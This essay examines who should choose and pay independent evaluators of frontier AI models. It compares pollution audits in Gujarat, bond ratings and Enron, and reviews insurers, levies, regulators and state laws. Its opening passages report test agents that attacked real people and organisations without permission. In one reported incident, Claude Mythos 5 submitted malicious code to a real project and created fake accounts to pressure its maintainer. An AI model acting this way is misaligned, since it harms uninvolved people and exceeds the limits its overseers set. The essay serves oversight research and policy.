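The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked its agents to break into three simulated networks. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet so that they could work like real attackers. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people or organizations without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

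The institute noticed the activity on July 28. It told OpenAI on August 3, and by the next day it had published an account that named both models. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute reports that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. OpenAI (2026) notes that the institute listed its own unclear instructions about internet use as a possible cause.

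In October the institute published a longer study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about an incident in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results make it harder to argue that the model had simply mistaken a real target for a simulated one.

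Anthropic responded with its own assessment of the incident, in which it described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", language about as blunt as anything the institute published.

The two episodes look like good evidence for public funding. The institute disclosed the number of incidents, the models' names and the dates, and promised an independent review, while Irregular disclosed far less. OpenAI's page on both episodes is also much more exact about the institute than about Irregular.

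But the institute could disclose what happened more easily, because its agents had done no known damage. Irregular's agents had got into real systems, which could lead to lawsuits. Irregular also had three competing customers and probably promised all of them confidentiality. A donor-funded evaluator with the same contracts and legal risk might have been just as vague.

Both episodes could make future tests less informative. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut its tests off from the internet until it has a better way to contain models. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees to internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests. The review is a reasonable response to a break-in, but it could give OpenAI more say over how evaluators test its models.

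### What can the record show?

Apollo's advice is only one case, but it shows that an evaluator with a business relationship to developers can recommend against deployment, and that a developer may publish the recommendation. The record is much less useful for estimating how often each arrangement allows bad news to be published.

Readers can't see suppressed findings, so the number of unfavorable findings an evaluator publishes doesn't show how many it withheld. Suppose one evaluator runs 20 tests, finds problems in ten and publishes all ten. Another runs 40 tests, finds problems in 20 and publishes only ten. The two would look equally frank to readers.

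Even serious incidents can stay hidden. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the Hugging Face attack became public: Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own reasons to disclose the breach, though OpenAI might have told the public anyway. Most bad test results have no outside victim who could disclose them.

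The table also has only 11 cases, and METR produced six of them, so comparing donor funding with developers' fees largely means comparing METR with two companies. METR might be unusually frank because of its founder or staff, and might have been about as frank if it had charged developers.

How much criticism an evaluator publishes also depends on the kind of work it does. METR often reviews a developer's written arguments, which naturally leads to published disagreements. Irregular tests how well models can hack, and has good security reasons to keep many results private. METR would probably still publish more criticism than Irregular if the two swapped funding.

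Differences in access cause a similar problem when readers compare developers. Anthropic appears often in the table partly because it lets METR read its private reports. A company that gives evaluators no access could have much worse problems and appear less often. Ranking developers by the number of published complaints would therefore penalize the more open ones.

Developers also publish bad news themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK institute found working jailbreaks in every round of testing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information when it didn't have to, assuming it hasn't left out the worst of it. When a developer publishes a paid evaluator's harsh finding, the finding may be public more because the developer was open than because the evaluator was independent.

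None of the evaluators in the table publicly told a developer to withdraw a model that was already on sale. The table includes METR's conclusions from three 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, and in all three METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Readers would see this pattern if the models really were safe enough, but also if evaluators criticized the reasoning freely and held back on the conclusion, where a harsh judgment would hurt the developer most.

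### A more informative comparison

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol nearly allowed a useful comparison of evaluators with different funding. METR and SecureBio, which rely on donors, tested it, as did Apollo and Irregular, which charge developers, and the UK institute, which has public money. But they mostly tested for different things, so when their reports differ, readers can't tell whether the funding or the subject is the reason.

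A better comparison would give several evaluators the same version of one model, with the same tasks, access and deadline. Each would write its report without seeing the others', and a neutral party would save a copy of every draft before the developer read it. Readers could then see what each evaluator left out and what changed after the developer's review.

Evaluators also differ in skill, so the study would need to separate what they found from what they reported. Researchers could train 20 known flaws into a test model and examine each evaluator's logs. If one evaluator found 15 flaws and reported all 15, while another found 15 and reported 10, the second would have left out a third of its findings. An evaluator that found only 10 and reported all of them would be less skilled but would have left nothing out.

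It would help to repeat the study with the developer paying an evaluator for one model and a donor paying the same evaluator for the next. If the evaluator were gentler whenever the developer paid, that would be much stronger evidence that funding influences evaluations than a difference between METR and Irregular.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment. Google kept the model's internal data secret, and AVERI did the same with its questions. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions. If evaluators with different funding shared a set of questions, they could use a setup like this to test the same model without revealing the questions to the developer.

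A cheaper study could use tests that evaluators have already run. A second evaluator could write its own summary from the first evaluator's raw logs, without seeing the original summary, and then compare the two. The developer would have to agree to share the logs, but nobody would need to run the model again.

Evaluators that know they are being studied will probably be more careful than usual, so a study that found no difference wouldn't prove that money has no effect on ordinary work. If evaluators paid by the developer still left out more of their findings, the effect in ordinary work would probably be larger.

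## Having someone else choose and pay the evaluator

Nobody seems to have tested whether changing who pays AI evaluators changes their reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It compared auditors hired by the factories with auditors the researchers assigned to factories at random.

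### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required a yearly environmental audit from factories likely to pollute heavily. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

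But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. One sign was the low price. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

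The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
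- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The table shows roughly what share of all readings fell within the legal limit.

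| Who took the reading | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 85% | 67% |
| The college that re-checked | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The four changes together therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though they didn't end them.

When the auditors that factories had hired falsified readings, they tended to report numbers just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading just under the limit probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

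Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it. So replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't fully explain why the reports improved. No one has published a comparison like this for AI evaluators.

The factories with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in wastewater and came from the worst polluters, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

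The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the factory's utilities made up over 70% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when the readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

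The study was too small to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, so something else could have caused the jump. They think the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still do no work. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show that paying auditors from a central pool would work by itself.

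### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

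When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

This doesn't prove that S&P's earlier ratings were right. Investors have interests too, since a low rating can make a bond cheaper to buy. But S&P raised its ratings only where it had a stronger motive, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If it had decided that its old standards were too harsh, it should have raised its ratings on other bonds as well.

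The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It argues that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor ratings. It found that even among mortgage securities in the 2008–2009 crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often, as the ratings implied they would.

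However, ratings can rank bonds in the right order and still all be too high, as they would be if an agency moved every bond up a grade. Investors can partly adjust for this by demanding more interest on every grade, but a government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how dangerous the model is, even if it is the safest on the market.

### What Enron paid its auditor

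In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen took in more than $8 billion a year worldwide, so less than 1% of its income came from Enron. A rule limiting each client to 10% of the firm's income wouldn't have caught the problem. The partners who looked after Enron had far more to lose than the firm did.

Most AI evaluators are so small that a limit on one developer's share of the whole organization's revenue works reasonably well. But Brundage and colleagues also list accounting, law and security-testing firms as possible auditors of AI developers. At a large firm, a team could depend on OpenAI for most of its work while OpenAI supplied a tiny share of the firm's revenue. The limit would have to apply to the team, or to the pay of the person who signs the report.

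After Enron collapsed, the United States set up a nonprofit board to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but this didn't become law. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor, so anyone designing an alternative for AI has few examples to copy.

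### Which parts would carry over to AI?

Paying evaluators from a central pool should carry over to AI fairly easily, but setting the fee would be hard. In Gujarat, the researchers could start from the regulator's standard charges for taking samples. AI evaluations have no standard price, and a fee that was too low would encourage evaluators to skip work, as auditors did when pollution audits were cheap.

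Random assignment is less practical for AI evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified for the same kind of work. METR, SecureBio and Irregular have different specialties, so a random draw would often assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A neutral body could choose the evaluator instead, or draw at random when several are qualified.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it costs a lot to learn about a client. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation, because an evaluator has to learn a developer's software and security rules before it can do much useful work. If neither side could renew the assignment, the evaluator would have no reason to please the developer in the final year.

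A developer may have a good reason to reject a particular evaluator, such as poor security or close ties to a rival. It could have the right to object once and give its reasons in writing. An unlimited right to object would let it choose its own evaluator by rejecting everyone else.

Re-checks would work for AI when a second team can repeat a measurement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have another auditor redo an audit with the same access. This would be more useful for a hacking test, where the two teams could compare success rates, than for a judgment about whether a company manages its risks well, since two honest experts could disagree about that.

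The accuracy bonus might even do harm in AI evaluation. The researchers in Gujarat could treat the colleges' readings as the truth, but if AI evaluators earned more by agreeing with a second evaluator, an evaluator that found a danger everybody else had missed would lose money. Rewarding evaluators for finding flaws planted in a test model would be safer.

The largest difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory, whereas most AI evaluators report to the developer and, if the contract allows it, to the public. If someone else paid AI evaluators, their reports could become more honest without developers having to respond to them.

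A new payer also couldn't force a developer to give the evaluator access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavorable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Refusing would then hurt the company's audit results, but the evaluator still wouldn't see the evidence.

### Insurers

A payer also influences which questions evaluators ask. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders examine how a model develops during training, because scheming might appear partway through and no longer be visible in the final version. According to MINT Research, Apollo doubts that developers would buy this as help with debugging. Developers already investigate the failures that bother them and have the least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider, so someone else may have to pay for that work.

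Brundage and colleagues are especially interested in insurers. An insurer that covered a developer against harm from its models could choose an evaluator, pay it, and use the report to set the premium. The insurer would want an accurate estimate of its likely losses, because a report that was too mild would lead it to charge too little for the large claims it might have to pay, and one that was too harsh would lead it to charge too much and lose the customer.

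At least one company in this business is interested in audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists the AI Underwriting Company among the funders of AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded. Two of the company's staff also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. But donating to an institute that studies audits is very different from buying evaluations of models.

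Insurers care less about the worst disasters than the public does. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a disaster that causes $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $500 million. The insurer would have good reason to pay for tests of common problems, such as faulty code or leaks of customer data, but much less reason to investigate whether a model could escape human control.

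The developer would also choose its insurer, so it could choose its evaluator indirectly, much as banks chose among rating agencies. If one insurer hired a strict evaluator and raised the premium, the developer could switch to an insurer whose evaluator was more lenient. Requiring every insurer to use an evaluator from an approved list could limit this.

Insurers have little reason to publish what they learn, because a good estimate of a developer's risk gives them an advantage over competitors. They also may not want to insure AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies. They also suggest that governments buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance for AI risks, which would make it harder for developers to go without it.

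### A levy on developers

Developers could instead pay into a common pool, and the people running it would choose the evaluators. Each developer would pay the same amount whatever the evaluators found, and couldn't send its money to a more lenient evaluator. This is the closest of the four options to the Gujarat experiment, although there the researchers raised the money and the factories paid nothing into the pool.

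Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. If five developers each earned $20 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, more than the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR collected in its best six months.

What the pool pays for depends on who runs it. If the developers' industry body is in charge, as it now is at the AI Safety Fund, it might avoid questions that would embarrass all its members. An independent board could pay for work no single developer would commission, such as the reviews of training that Apollo has proposed or a direct comparison of several companies' safeguards.

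The pool would also become the evaluators' most important customer, so an evaluator that upset the board could lose most of its income, even though it would no longer risk losing OpenAI's fees by upsetting OpenAI. A poor decision by the board would affect the whole field. The board could reduce this risk by giving evaluators long assignments and letting an outside panel hear their complaints.

If the levy were voluntary, a developer could stop paying after a harsh report. If five developers had been contributing equally, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. Making the levy mandatory would prevent this, but lawmakers would have to decide what to tax. A levy on revenue would raise almost nothing from a company that gave away a powerful model.

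### A regulator

A regulator could choose private evaluators and pay them from its budget or from fees it charged developers. The UK AI Security Institute does its own tests, but a regulator could also hire METR for one job and SecureBio for another. If the law gave it the power, the regulator could require developers to grant evaluators access and punish developers for what the evaluators found.

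A regulator mainly wants to know whether a company has broken the law. That can be a much narrower question than whether a model is dangerous, especially when the law predates the risk. If an evaluator found a new kind of deception that no rule covers, the regulator might have no use for the report.

Regulators don't always use good information even when they have it. In Gujarat, the regulator considered the old audits so unreliable that it gave them little more than a formal review. If a regulator approved the developer's safety plans the year before, a damaging report would also embarrass the regulator, which would be paying the evaluator.

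Government money also has political risks. Brundage and colleagues want the body that oversees auditors to have several sources of funding and to be acceptable in more than one country, so that no single government can capture it. This would be hard to arrange, but developers sell the same models around the world, so a report that only one government trusted would be less useful.

### Business customers

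Hospitals, banks and other companies that rely on AI could choose and pay an evaluator, either separately or as a group. They would want to know whether the model works for them. A hospital might pay to find out how often a model gives wrong medical advice, or whether it leaks patients' records.

Customers who chose and paid the evaluator would have no reason to prefer a mild report, because they would lose money or harm their own clients if they bought a bad product. Large buyers could refuse to sign a contract until the developer gave their evaluator access.

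But customers would pay mainly to learn about their own risks. A bank has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. It has even less reason to investigate models that the developer uses only internally, because the bank will never buy them.

Customers may also wait for somebody else to pay, because once a report is public, every hospital can read it, including those that didn't pay. The customers who paid could keep it private, but then the public wouldn't learn what the evaluator found. Rating agencies had a similar problem when they charged investors, who could pass ratings on to people who hadn't paid.

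A government that buys AI for its own departments could be an exception, since it is responsible for the public as well as its own systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defense. This would increase demand for audits, but the developer might still hire the auditor unless the contract said otherwise.

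### Little has changed since January

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any of these payers because there was so little evidence about how well they work. They called for urgent research and for progress toward alternatives by the end of the year. By early December there was more discussion, but no insurer, levy or group of customers appeared to be regularly funding evaluations of frontier models.

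In August, after AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, someone asked Brundage on X whether Google had paid. MINT Research reports that he said AVERI took no compensation, in line with its policy. For larger-scale auditing, he raised the idea of pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting toward developers' money and weak standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

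A rule like this would let developers cover the cost without controlling who got the work. It would be simpler than a levy, since each developer could pay for its own evaluation at a price the selecting body had set. But a developer that could delay payment or dispute the bill would still have some influence over the evaluator. New York's attorney general dealt with a related problem in 2008 by getting rating agencies to agree to collect their fees upfront. AI developers could also pay before the evaluator starts work.

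AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the test, and neither published a safety score. The test was meant to try out the method, so the lack of a score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was hiding a bad result. But readers know no more about the model's safety than if Google had paid for the test.

Donors fund AVERI, so they are paying much of the cost of working out who should fund evaluators in their place. When AVERI launched, The Decoder reported that the organization had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff.

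### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, doesn't give the job of choosing or paying to anyone else. It tries to make the existing arrangements safer. Brundage and colleagues describe three requirements that bear on independence:

- **Pay.** The fee can't depend on the results.
- **Disclosure.** The evaluator must reveal potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Readers should also be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits there were on access and publication.
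- **Methods.** The evaluator decides what to measure, how to draw out the model's abilities and what counts as success. It doesn't just confirm that the developer's chosen tests came out as reported.

The rule on methods matters because a developer can influence results without changing the evaluator's fee. If OpenAI could decide what counted as a successful hack, even a financially independent evaluator might report a reassuring number.

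METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND, AVERI, Princeton's HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs founded the forum that wrote the standard, AEF-1. Members don't necessarily follow it in every report, but METR used the AEF-1 checklist for the assessment of Anthropic's research, and Transluce plans to use it at OpenAI.

Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Irregular, which are not founders, all charge developers, so AEF-1's rules on fees and financial dependence would matter more for them than for METR. Apollo and FAR.AI already have some similar rules, so adopting AEF-1 might not require them to change much.

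No developer seems to have promised to meet AEF-1 in all its outside evaluations. This limits what the standard can do, because developers write or negotiate the contracts. The forum recommends using the standard when drafting contracts, but a developer can hire an evaluator that accepts weaker terms unless all evaluators insist on the same ones.

### What the laws say

The European Union's code of practice leaves each company that signs it to find its own qualified outside evaluator, and it doesn't appear to have anyone else pay. Companies have a reason to sign, because following the code gives them a presumption that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code therefore creates demand for evaluators, but a company that didn't search hard might conclude that nobody was qualified.

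California and New York do not require an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, large developers there must instead describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer that used outsiders very little could apparently comply by saying so.

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that each one must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant.

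The first American law to require these audits keeps the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues wanted to move away from. AVERI endorsed the law anyway, which makes sense if the alternative was no audit at all, since developers can no longer choose to invite no auditor.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes an exception for the audit fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results.

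Such a rule could affect several existing evaluators. If Apollo sold its Watcher software to OpenAI, it would have a financial interest beyond the audit fee and might not qualify to audit OpenAI. A strict reading could also cover METR's free tokens, though that case is less obvious. But a rule about the auditor's relationship with the developer doesn't clearly cover an auditor whose shareholder is the developer's main rival.

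The Illinois audit is annual, so each year the developer can also replace an auditor it found too strict. Gujarat had the same basic arrangement, with yearly audits, penalties for false reports and a limit on how long an auditor could stay with a factory. Auditors there still reported 29% of readings falsely.

Audits in Illinois might be more reliable than those in Gujarat, because frontier developers are few and famous, journalists will read their audits, and a large audit firm caught lying about one would lose clients elsewhere. But pollution is easier to measure than a company's compliance with its own safety rules, so outsiders may find it harder to catch an auditor who was too lenient.

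The public will see only part of each audit. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. By contrast, a regulator in Gujarat received the full audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor confirm in writing that the developer's summary is fair, which would cost little and reveal no secrets.

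Federal lawmakers are considering audits too. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, the "Great American AI Act". A discussion draft is easy to change, so the sponsors could still require developers to pay for an audit without letting them choose the auditor.

Illinois also has time to do this before its first audits begin in 2028. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer for three years, and have the developer pay a fee set in advance. It would need only a small office, since few companies earn enough to fall under the law. The state could then have a second auditor repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.
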